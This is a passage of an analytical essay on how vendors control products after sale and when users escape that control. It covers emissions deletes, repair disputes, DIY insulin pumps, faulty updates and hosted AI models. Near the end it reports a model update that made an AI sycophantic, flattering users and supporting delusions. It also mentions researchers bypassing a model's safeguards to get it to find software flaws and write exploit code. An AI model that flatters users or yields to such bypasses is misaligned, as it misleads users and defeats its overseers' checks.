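The larger estimate therefore relies on a rough assumption about market share for more than 200,000 of its trucks. It also leaves out the 12 product lines without data and every truck whose owner altered the software but kept the hardware working. On the other hand, the percentages compare ten years of deletions with the trucks registered in 2016, and some deleted trucks must have been scrapped by then. The EPA stressed that it was describing its own cases, not estimating a national rate. DieselNet (2020) said the report appeared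 to be the first attempt in any country to quantify this kind of tampering. A fair reading of the report is that roughly one truck in ten was deleted, though the true rate could be well above or below that.

In tests, deleted trucks emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as intact ones. The EPA calculated that the extra NOx from all the deleted trucks equalled the emissions of more than 9 million additional intact pickups, although only 5.8 million diesels of this class were registered. On average, each deletion added as much NOx as 17 intact trucks would emit.

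Escaping a more effective safeguard can do more harm. Trucks sold from 2010, which had the most advanced emissions controls, made up 37 percent of the deleted trucks but produced 58 percent of the extra NOx. Deleting the controls on one of these trucks added about 1.6 tons over its remaining life, compared with 0.23 tons for a truck from 2003 to 2006.

About half the deletions took place by the time the truck was three years old, and more than 85 percent by the time it was eight, so owners were not mainly getting rid of worn-out equipment.

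### The retreat from enforcement

The EPA made defeat devices, which disable emissions controls, a national enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023. In the few years to November 2020, it resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. But on 21 January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop criminally prosecuting people and companies that sell defeat devices, according to Guillén's *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (2026). An internal memo also told prosecutors to drop existing cases, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026). The department's stated reasons, quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026), included efficient use of resources and avoiding "overcriminalization".

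Defendants already convicted benefited too. In March a parts company won an early end to its probation and relief from its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented it. In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted in tampering cases, according to Guillén's *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (2026). On 3 December he issued 63 more pardons and commutations, some for violations of the Clean Air Act, according to Scripps News' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations, including those for drug charges* (2026).

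Civil penalties remain. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* puts them at $45,268 per tampered engine and $4,527 per device sold.

The government has also been loosening a lock inside the trucks themselves. Since 2010, nearly all new diesel trucks have used diesel exhaust fluid to reduce NOx, and the driver has to refill it. If the fluid runs out or a sensor fails, the truck's software cuts its power, in some cases limiting it to five miles per hour. EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* says this power loss was meant to secure compliance but has caused delays and economic hardship for farmers and truckers.

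Under guidance the EPA issued in August 2025, new trucks could run for up to 650 miles or 10 hours after a fault before losing any power, and would lose less after that, according to FleetOwner's *Trump EPA weakens DEF derates*. By law the EPA can't order changes to vehicles already in use, so it urged manufacturers to provide software updates for them. Mack and Volvo expanded their updates in July 2026, giving owners more time to fix a problem before the truck slows down, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Mack, Volvo Expand DEF Derate Software Updates* (2026).

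EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), published that month, would go further and replace forced power loss on new diesels with warning lights or sounds. It would also shorten the warranties on emissions controls. EPA (2026) said the whole package would save $12 billion and keep nearly 90 percent of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 rule it amends. Environmental groups replied in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the agency had not tried to measure the extra NOx from trucks running without the fluid. Clark (2026) reported in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that the rule was still not final on 16 November.

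Ending forced power loss could raise or lower the escape rate. Owners who fear being stranded would have less reason to delete their trucks' emissions controls. But owners who don't want to buy the fluid could stop refilling it and ignore the warning, without a mechanic's help. The EPA's count ends in 2019, so it can't show which effect is larger.

### What moves the escape rate

An owner has a financial reason to escape when:

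G > c + pF + L

Here G is what the owner gains, c is the money and effort required, p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and L is the value of any services the owner would lose. Owners don't literally do this sum, and some have moral objections or never learn that escape is possible. But the formula helps explain why the escape rate is so much higher for trucks than for phones.

The gain from deleting a truck's emissions controls can be large. The EPA lists lower maintenance costs, better fuel economy and more power among the motives. One business charged up to $4,500 per truck (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*), so its customers presumably expected to gain at least that much. By contrast, most Wii owners had little use for homebrew, and fewer iPhone owners now want a jailbreak.

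A deleted truck also loses no services, because it can drive without the manufacturer's servers. The owner of a modified Xbox 360 risked being banned from online play. A vendor can raise L by offering an online service that customers value.

The risk of getting caught may explain some of the differences between states. The EPA estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from 18.6 percent of heavy diesel pickups in North Dakota, 15 percent in Idaho and only 1.8 percent in California. California's stricter enforcement of emissions rules is a likely reason for its low rate, but owners there may also use their trucks differently. The state figures are less reliable than the national one. They come from about 150,000 invoices in 18 cases, and they would understate California's rate if the sellers in those cases avoided doing business there.

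Paid escape services may matter most, because they require only money from an owner. The business that charged up to $4,500 altered trucks' software remotely and brought in $4.3 million in two years. Even if every customer paid the maximum price, it must have served at least 950 trucks. Its owner, one of those pardoned in July, had been sentenced to four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, about 0.6 percent of the revenue.

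The fine alone would have deterred almost no one, so the end of criminal prosecution removes the more serious threat. Civil penalties could still deter sellers if the government enforced them. A seller who earns $4,500 from a truck and risks a $45,268 penalty would expect to lose money if the chance of paying exceeded about 10 percent. Most sellers probably face a lower chance than that, and a small business may be unable to pay a penalty on hundreds of trucks.

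Enforcers can also work efficiently by targeting sellers. The products in the EPA's estimate came from 28 companies, an average of about 20,000 trucks each. Shutting down one seller could prevent thousands of future deletions, unless its customers went to a competitor, but it would not repair trucks already on the road.

### When one percent matters

A vendor that knows its escape rate still has to ask how much harm each escaped product does. Total harm is:

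H = (number of compliant products × harm from each) + (number of escaped products × harm from each)

In a hypothetical example, 1 percent of a million products have escaped vendor control, and each of the rest does one unit of harm a year. If none had escaped, total harm would be 1 million units a year.

| Harm from each escaped product | Harm from 990,000 compliant products | Harm from 10,000 escaped products | Total |
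|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 990,000 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 100 units | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,990,000 |
| 1,000 units | 990,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,990,000 |

If an escaped product does twice the harm of a compliant one, a 1 percent escape rate raises total harm by only 1 percent, and the vendor can reasonably ignore the escapes. If an escaped product does 100 times the harm, the total nearly doubles. At 1,000 times, escaped products cause 91 percent of the harm, and making the compliant ones safer would barely reduce the total.

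If a fraction e of products escape and each does r times the harm of a compliant one, total harm rises by e × (r − 1). DoveRunner reports that modified phones are between 3 and about 3,000 times as exposed to threats as ordinary phones. At DoveRunner's escape rate of 0.1 percent, escape could raise total exposure across all phones by anything from 0.2 percent to 300 percent. A precise escape rate is of little use for estimating total harm when the harm per product is this uncertain.

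The environmental groups' estimate for exhaust fluid is more informative. They calculated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without it, NOx from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 21 to 38 percent, causing 16,200 to 37,300 early deaths. By the same formula, each vehicle without the fluid would emit roughly 12 to 20 times as much NOx as one with it, and an escape rate of 5 to 10 percent would double total emissions. The groups oppose the proposal, and they assumed the 2 percent rather than forecasting it. But 2 percent seems plausible, given how many pickup owners disabled their emissions controls when that was a crime.

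A lock can be well worth having even when escaped products cause half the remaining harm. Suppose each of a million products would do 100 units of harm without the lock and 1 unit with it. Without the lock, the total harm would be 100 million units. With the lock and a 1 percent escape rate, the total is 1.99 million, so the lock prevents 98 percent of the harm.

That calculation assumes that the people who escape are typical users, which is often wrong. Suppose instead that the 10,000 users who escape would cause 90 million of the 100 million units of harm. The escape rate is still 1 percent, but the lock now prevents only about 9 percent of the harm. This case is more worrying for a safety lever because people who intend harm have the strongest reason to get around it.

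When any one escaped product could cause a rare disaster, the number of escaped products matters more than their share. If each of 10,000 escaped products has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. If the vendor sells ten times as many products and the escape rate stays at 1 percent, at least one disaster is almost certain.

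## What the control costs users, and when escaping it is justified

Owners who remove their trucks' emissions controls pollute the air that everyone breathes. Other users have better reasons to escape a vendor's control, because vendors sometimes use it against the people who bought the product.

### The Revolv hub

Revolv's hub was a small box that linked a home's lights, locks, thermostat and speakers to one app. It went on sale around September 2013 for $299. The price included a "lifetime subscription" to the online service the hub needed, according to Perzanowski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest bought the company in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, Nest announced that every hub would stop working in May. One owner, whom Tusikov quotes, expected to lose his landscape lighting, his security lights and a home-made burglar deterrent.

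The letter to customers, which The Next Web printed, said that Nest's newer system was more secure and more useful, and that the company could no longer devote resources to Revolv. When owners protested, Nest pointed out that it had given 75 days' notice and offered to discuss compensation case by case, according to Fortune (2016). Within a couple of weeks it was offering full refunds.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, investigated. Its staff told Nest they were concerned that reasonable buyers would not expect a company to make their hubs unusable, and that buyers could not have avoided the loss (FTC, 2016). But they closed the case without action, and without deciding whether Nest had broken the law, because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was refunding the price.

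Nest's argument about resources is partly reasonable, since no company can run a server forever for a product that earns nothing, but it doesn't fully explain why the hubs had to become useless. The app already reached the hub partly over the home's own Wi-Fi, so a final update might have kept basic functions working without the server. That update would have taken engineering time, which Nest evidently preferred to use for other work.

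Tusikov accepts remote disabling for dangerous products such as the Galaxy Note 7, but objects when a company disables working devices to serve its business. Nest's disabling of devices fails that test because Nest had no safety reason for it.

### Ink

HP sells many printers at a loss and makes its profit on ink. In September 2016, a check in software that HP had installed earlier caused many of its inkjet printers to start rejecting other makers' cartridges at about the same time. HP apologised for communicating badly and offered an optional update that removed the check from those printers. But it kept the practice, which it calls "dynamic security", for later models. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million in 2020, partly for not telling buyers clearly about the restriction.

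HP says the check protects its inventions and the quality of printing. In January 2024 its chief executive, Enrique Lores, added that a cartridge could carry a virus into the printer and from there into a network. Researchers in a programme that HP paid for had shown such an attack, but HP knew of no case outside the laboratory. The check fits the commercial motive better than the security one, because it rejects any cartridge without an HP chip, even a harmless one, and accepts refilled cartridges that still have HP's chip.

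In 2025 HP settled an American class action by agreeing to let owners of some models decline updates containing the check, but customers received no money.

### Tractors

A modern tractor has dozens of sensors and small computers, and a fault in one can stop the machine during a harvest. Finding the fault, or getting the tractor to accept a new part, often requires the manufacturer's software. In January 2025, the FTC sued Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, in a case that eventually included five states as plaintiffs. They said Deere gave the full version of its repair software only to authorised dealers, so farmers paid more and waited longer for repairs.

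Deere called the lawsuit baseless. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere also argued it could not monopolise repairs because it didn't carry them out itself. That argument is weak because a manufacturer can profit from restricting repairs through its dealers.

The two sides announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) states that by the end of the year, Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on terms that take account of what they can afford. The order lasts ten years and covers future tools once more than half of Deere's American dealer locations have them, which stops Deere from moving the important functions into a new program. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reported that the deal had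 raised questions about why the government did not go to trial. The settlement binds only Deere, whereas a court ruling against the company could have influenced other manufacturers.

Deere's settlement requires it to open functions that include pairing new electronic parts with a machine and restarting one after an emissions-related shutdown (Wisconsin DOJ, 2026). A farmer with a failed sensor needs the restart function to get back to work, but someone who has removed the emissions controls might want it too, and the software may not be able to tell them apart. Still, honest farmers now have a lawful way to restart their machines. Under the settlement, Deere can also keep some remote powers, such as the lock used on the harvesters stolen from Melitopol.

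Deere also agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to farmers in a separate class action. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, checked the settlement records for his own farm and 12 others and reported missing invoices, duplicates and repairs charged to people who had already sold the machine. He asked the court to pause the deadlines. Martin (2026) reported in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* that a preliminary hearing was due on 4 December. Farmers have until 31 December to claim unless the court changes the date.

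Karl Bode's Techdirt article *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) reports that legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 repair bills in 2026, but that no state had yet enforced a repair law. It also reports that a private company filed the first lawsuits under Colorado's law. The company, Acme Revival, connects owners with repair technicians, and it sued the makers of payment terminals, meeting cameras and film equipment.

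The newest laws also leave vendors considerable control. Texas's law, which took effect on 1 September 2026, lets a manufacturer require remote authorisation before a part or tool will work, so an owner can have a legal right to a part that still needs activation, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). Connecticut's law took effect in July, and Kansas's covers only equipment made for sale there from July 2027. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

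### Do people learn to refuse updates?

After HP's printers began rejecting cartridges in 2016, EFF warned the company that customers who felt tricked by one update would avoid later ones, including security fixes. If EFF was right, a vendor that uses updates to sell ink also makes it harder to fix security flaws in the printers it has sold.

Even a small effect could matter. In the earlier example, a safety update protected about 84 percent of a million devices. If an unpopular update led one in twenty of the people who normally install updates to stop, that share would fall to about 80 percent, leaving another 42,000 devices without that fix or later ones.

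The best direct evidence comes from interviews with 37 non-expert Windows users in *Betrayed by Updates* (2014), by Kami Vaniea, Emilee Rader and Rick Wash. Bad experiences, such as an update that unexpectedly changed how a program looked, had led people to avoid later updates, including those that mattered for security. Many found it hard to judge why an update was necessary or whether it was worth installing. But 37 interviews can't show how common this is. The complaints were also mostly about annoying changes, and users might react more strongly to an update designed to take something away.

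Apple, by contrast, does not seem to have put many owners off updating when it slowed their phones. In December 2017 it admitted that updates had slowed iPhones with worn batteries, which it said prevented sudden shutdowns. Tusikov notes that Italy fined Apple and Samsung over updates that slowed phones. Yet Apple's figures show that about 75 percent of its devices had the next major version, iOS 12, in January 2019, compared with 65 percent for iOS 11 a year earlier. However, Apple promoted iOS 12 as making old phones faster, which gave wary owners a reason to update.

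A better test would compare how many owners installed security updates before and after a hostile update. HP could make this comparison for its printers but has not published the figures. Some owners do refuse updates to avoid hostile changes, and Sony's removal of Linux gave a few PlayStation 3 owners a direct reason to. But there is only weak evidence that this happens often enough to reduce safety across a whole product.

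### The old insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take doses that keep their blood sugar in a safe range. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that reads their glucose every few minutes. For years the pump did not respond to the sensor's readings, so the wearer, or a parent up at night, had to adjust it by hand.

Some patients and parents wrote software that reads the glucose sensor, predicts where the level is heading and adjusts the insulin every few minutes. The software needed a pump that would take commands from another device, and most pumps would not. Some older Medtronic pumps did because of a security flaw, so people looked for second-hand ones long after Medtronic had stopped selling them. The first commercial system that automated part of the dosing got American approval in September 2016, more than a year after users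 had started running their own.

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients not to use unauthorised combinations of devices, after one patient's system gave too much insulin and the patient needed medical treatment. In June it also warned about the older pumps, which Medtronic was recalling because someone nearby could exploit the flaw to change a pump's settings and deliver a dangerous dose. Medtronic could not fix the flaw with an update. It had identified about 4,000 American patients who might still have such a pump, and it offered them newer models. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack.

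People who had automated their dosing would lose the automation if they accepted the replacement. They had to weigh the risk of a kind of attack that nobody had reported against a benefit they saw every night.

Burnside and colleagues later measured that benefit in a randomised trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. They assigned 97 children and adults in New Zealand to either open-source automated dosing or an ordinary pump and sensor for 24 weeks. The main measure was the share of the day a person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

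| Group | People | Time in range at the start | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source automation | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor, no automation | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about three hours and twenty minutes more each day in the target range. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar or the dangerous acid build-up that too little insulin can cause.

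The trial used a newer pump, so it provides little evidence about the safety of the recalled ones. Participants also had support from the researchers, which someone building a system from online instructions would lack. The trial compared the software with no automation, so it doesn't show that home-made systems work better than the commercial ones available by then. But it does confirm the users' main claim, that their method worked.

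In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that a non-profit had developed from the patients' software. A new pump brought the app's technology to the American market in 2025. Patients can now get much of what the old pumps offered from a product with a vendor, regulatory approval and a way to receive fixes.

I think the pump users were justified in escaping the vendor's control, mainly because they bore most of the risk themselves and at first had no equally good authorised product. Parents who chose this for a child are a harder case, but they would have had to make dosing decisions for the child anyway. Removing a truck's emissions controls meets neither condition, because other people breathe the exhaust and the owner could have driven the truck with the controls in place. The argument for using the old pumps weakened as approved systems improved, although some people still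 could not get those systems because of cost or insurance.

### Updates that do the damage

Even a well-meaning vendor can harm its customers through an update. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects business computers from attack. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, the fault crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all those running Windows. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

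CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the machines crashed each time they started, before they could receive a fix through the usual update channel, so staff had to repair each one by hand.

The high coverage that makes an update valuable as a safety lever is what makes a bad one so damaging. If a vendor can reach 98 percent of its devices within an hour, its mistakes can reach them just as quickly. Staged release limits this. The vendor sends the update to a small group first, waits for signs of trouble and continues only if there are none. If *N* is the number of devices, *f* the share in the first group and *d* the chance of noticing a fault before continuing, then a faulty update damages on average:

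*N* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*)]

If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have failed, because crashes are hard to miss and *d* would have been close to 1. With a subtler fault that the vendor notices only half the time (*d* = 0.5), an average of about 4.3 million machines would fail.

Staging also delays good updates. Waiting a day after updating the first 1 percent of machines would leave the other 8.4 million without the new protection for that day, which matters when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. CrowdStrike had treated this kind of update as urgent. Its customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the main program, but not on the rapid updates that defined which threats it looked for. After the failure, CrowdStrike began staging those too and gave customers more say over when they received them.

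Staging would have done much less against the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Attackers got into the company's systems and added malicious code to Orion before SolarWinds signed it. Customers who installed the updates released between March and June 2020 received the code with a genuine signature, so it would have passed the kind of check an iPhone makes. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers, whom the American government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

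The malicious code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, so a short trial on a few machines would not have revealed it. Nobody noticed it until December, when the security firm FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

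Customers who had put off updating Orion that spring escaped the attack. This was more luck than good judgement, because compromised updates are rare, while old software leaves known flaws open to anyone. Still, refusing an update is sometimes safer than accepting it, and customers can't know in advance when that will be.

### DJI gives up its no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the consumer drones flown in the United States. From 2013 its software kept them out of places such as the airspace around major airports, unless the pilot got permission to unlock the zone. On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced this block in the United States with a warning, based on the aviation regulator's maps, that the pilot can dismiss.

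DJI said that responsibility belongs with the pilot and enforcement with the authorities. No American rule had ever required the no-fly zones, and the regulator had since begun requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps police find an offender. DJI had made a similar change in several European countries a year earlier. Under the old system, even a fire crew or a surveyor with official permission to fly could be unable to take off until DJI unlocked the drone.

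The timing of the decision drew criticism. Four days earlier, a private drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service during the wildfires. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the decision a "remarkable shift" in safety strategy and feared its effect on pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. DJI was also facing a possible American ban, and giving up control over drones in American skies might have seemed politically useful. The company denied that politics played any part.

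Schulman's concern is the strongest. Someone determined to fly near an airport could already have bought another make of drone or found a way around the zones. The lock mattered most for careless drone pilots, who may tap past a warning but can't fly a drone that won't take off. Similarly, Tesla's drivers could ignore a safeguard they had to switch on. The effect of the change is hard to measure because aircraft pilots who report a drone near an airport can rarely identify the model.

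DJI's decision also shows that a vendor can remove a voluntary safety control whenever it wants. If the public depends on such a control, a regulator has to require it or be ready to replace it.

### The law on breaking locks

American law prohibits some ways of escaping vendor control even when they harm nobody. Section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law in 1998, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 12*). Copyright covers software, so the ban can apply to the software in a tractor or a hospital scanner as well as to a film.

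Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years, according to Federal Register (2024). *Copyright Law of the United States* also bans supplying tools and services for breaking these locks, and the exemptions are no defence against that second ban. A farmer may therefore have permission to unlock a tractor but be unable to buy the means to do it, so the exemption is most useful to the few people with the skill to do it alone. The Deere settlement could help far more farmers, because it requires the vendor to supply the tool.

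The exemptions are up for renewal. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing all but one of them without a full review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. They include the one for repairing cars, boats and farm vehicles, despite concerns from carmakers (Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*).

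The exception is medical device repair. Philips and a device makers' trade association argued that manufacturers sell their servicing software separately and lock it separately from the software that treats patients. Independent repairers replied that without the exemption, hospitals must pay the manufacturer's price or leave a machine broken. On 1 September, a federal appeals court had rejected the makers' challenge to the exemption. The Office will now take evidence from both sides until March 2027.

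An exemption from section 1201 can permit someone to break a digital lock, but it can't give them access to a vendor's server. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. An official said the request was "not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The researchers' main difficulty was that companies could suspend their accounts, a power that doesn't come from section 1201.

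Copyright is also an odd basis for deciding which escapes to allow. The Office mainly asks whether a use infringes copyright and whether the ban prevents that use. Regulators of cars, drugs or aircraft judge whether an escape endangers other people, and their rules still apply to someone who has an exemption.

### Handing over control when support ends

Vendors often stop supporting a product while it still works, and buyers seldom know when this will happen. In 2024 FTC staff found that the websites for nearly 89 percent of 184 connected products did not say how long the product would receive updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted the same year, requires at least five years of support for most such products, but many of them will last longer.

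Zittrain's safety bond and Hoofnagle and colleagues' kill switch would each help owners of abandoned devices, but neither would supply new security fixes. Bradley and Barrera (2023), in *Escaping Vendor Mortality*, propose a way to provide them. They begin by noting that to support a device, a vendor must still exist, want to provide updates and have the technical means. Charging for updates might keep a vendor interested, but it doesn't help if the company goes bankrupt or loses the tools it used to build the software.

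They would therefore design devices on the assumption that the vendor will disappear. Each device would keep its hardware-specific code separate, so that outsiders could maintain the rest of the software without rewriting that code. It would also check whether the vendor was still active, using signs such as replies from its servers and the date of the last update. If these stopped for long enough, the device would automatically switch to updates from a trusted community group, if one existed.

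The hard part is switching to a new maintainer safely. Bradley and Barrera point out that a device can't distinguish a helpful stranger replacing its software from an attacker doing the same. An attacker who blocked the vendor's messages might trigger the handover early. A long waiting period would reduce that risk but leave the device without fixes in the meantime. The device may also have to authenticate its new maintainer decades later, when today's cryptography may no longer be secure.

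Publishing the vendor's signing key would be simpler, but then anyone could sign malicious software for every device still in use. A safer last update would let each owner approve new software for their own device, ideally by pressing a physical button on it, so that no single key worked on every device. That would suit a home hub like Revolv's. On a drone or a diesel engine, it would also let every owner remove the safeguards, so a regulator might reasonably require another company to take over the vendor's key instead.

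## AI models and agents that run on the vendor's servers

A hosted AI model is a case of service tethering, because the vendor's servers compute every answer. The customer has only an account, whereas people who bought a Revolv hub at least still had the device after Nest abandoned it.

The vendor can change the product without touching anything the customer owns. It can switch the model to a newer or earlier version under the same name, add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, remove a function such as web browsing, suspend an account or stop serving a whole country. As with Waymo's cars, a change reaches nearly all users, because they can't refuse it or keep the old version.

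### The range of corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave the first full account of how an AI vendor could use these powers as safety levers. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of their approach from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. They argued that testing before release would never catch every danger, partly because people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. They sorted the possible corrections into five categories:

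| Category | What the vendor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or serves only an approved list | OpenAI blocked access from Italy |
| Frequency limits | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | A lower hourly limit on requests |
| Capability restrictions | Filters answers, or limits how much text the model can handle or how far it can act alone | A filter for answers that look like malicious code |
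| Use restrictions | Bars high-stakes uses, or cuts the model off from tools | A ban on use in self-driving cars |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power or destroys it | Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within 16 hours |

This range gives a vendor options between doing nothing and shutting down. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a vendor raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes agents built on its model much more useful. Some people then use the agents to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The vendor restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

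O'Brien and colleagues also wanted vendors to decide in advance who may act. In another of their cases, a model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning. The company's plan already allows the security team on duty to shut it down, so they do so while the chief executive is asleep.

They still expected vendors to hesitate to shut down a model. A shutdown breaks the products that other companies have built on the model. The vendor loses income, some customers move to a competitor, and others may sue if their contracts promised uninterrupted service. A less careful competitor can gain from this. The vendor may also doubt that withdrawing its model will help for long if open-weight models are about to catch up.

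These costs grow as more businesses come to depend on a model. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days, were easier to withdraw because hardly anyone had built on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggested backup systems for safety-critical customers and contracts that allow for withdrawal. They also suggested that AI companies pool some of the losses from a withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

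All this depends on the vendor keeping control of access. Some customers reach a hosted model through a cloud company, and some of the vendor's partners may hold the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted vendors to require such partners to carry out corrections too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had even supported delusions.

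| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI released the update |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving |
| Late that night | It changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring the previous version |
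| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

The Decoder (2025) gives the dates for the last step. Restoring the old version took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The whole episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI changed nothing for roughly the first three. By comparison, a tenth of the cars in Tesla's Autopilot recall still lacked the new software after more than three months.

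The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write sample answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update it added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

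OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, much as CrowdStrike began to do after its faulty update. The trial didn't help, because the group seemed to like the new version. This made *d*, the chance of noticing the fault in time in the formula for staged release, low. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later promised to add such a test and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

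Control over the servers therefore let OpenAI fix the problem faster, but did not help it recognise the problem sooner. This fault was obvious enough for users to notice within days, but a slight bias in a model's advice could last much longer. OpenAI also could not take back what the model had already told people.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI found it harder to retire GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it would shut GPT-4o down. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying customers could keep the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

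OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez put that at about 100,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use it through the company's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Some users were trying to build a replacement on their own computers, using GPT-4o to train it.

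Unlike iPhone owners, who can keep an old version of iOS by refusing to update, users could not keep GPT-4o against OpenAI's wishes. But OpenAI changed its mind after enough customers complained. O'Brien and colleagues had described this kind of commercial pressure.

This only mildly tested whether a vendor would hold firm against protests, because OpenAI justified the retirement by low use and better replacements, not by danger. But the protesters also objected to the added safeguards in newer models, which checked for signs of health problems and discouraged the close relationships some people had formed with GPT-4o. The people who fought hardest to keep the old model were probably among those the safeguards were meant to protect.

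### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 a government forced the American company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to deny every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the Fable and Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order by letter. Late that evening, Anthropic said it was disabling both models for everyone, according to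 Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality immediately. A vendor can exclude only the groups it can identify, and SpaceX had the same problem in Ukraine before the register existed. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, which the order didn't cover.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it did name the models it had tested. The government gave no details of its concern in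 its letter.

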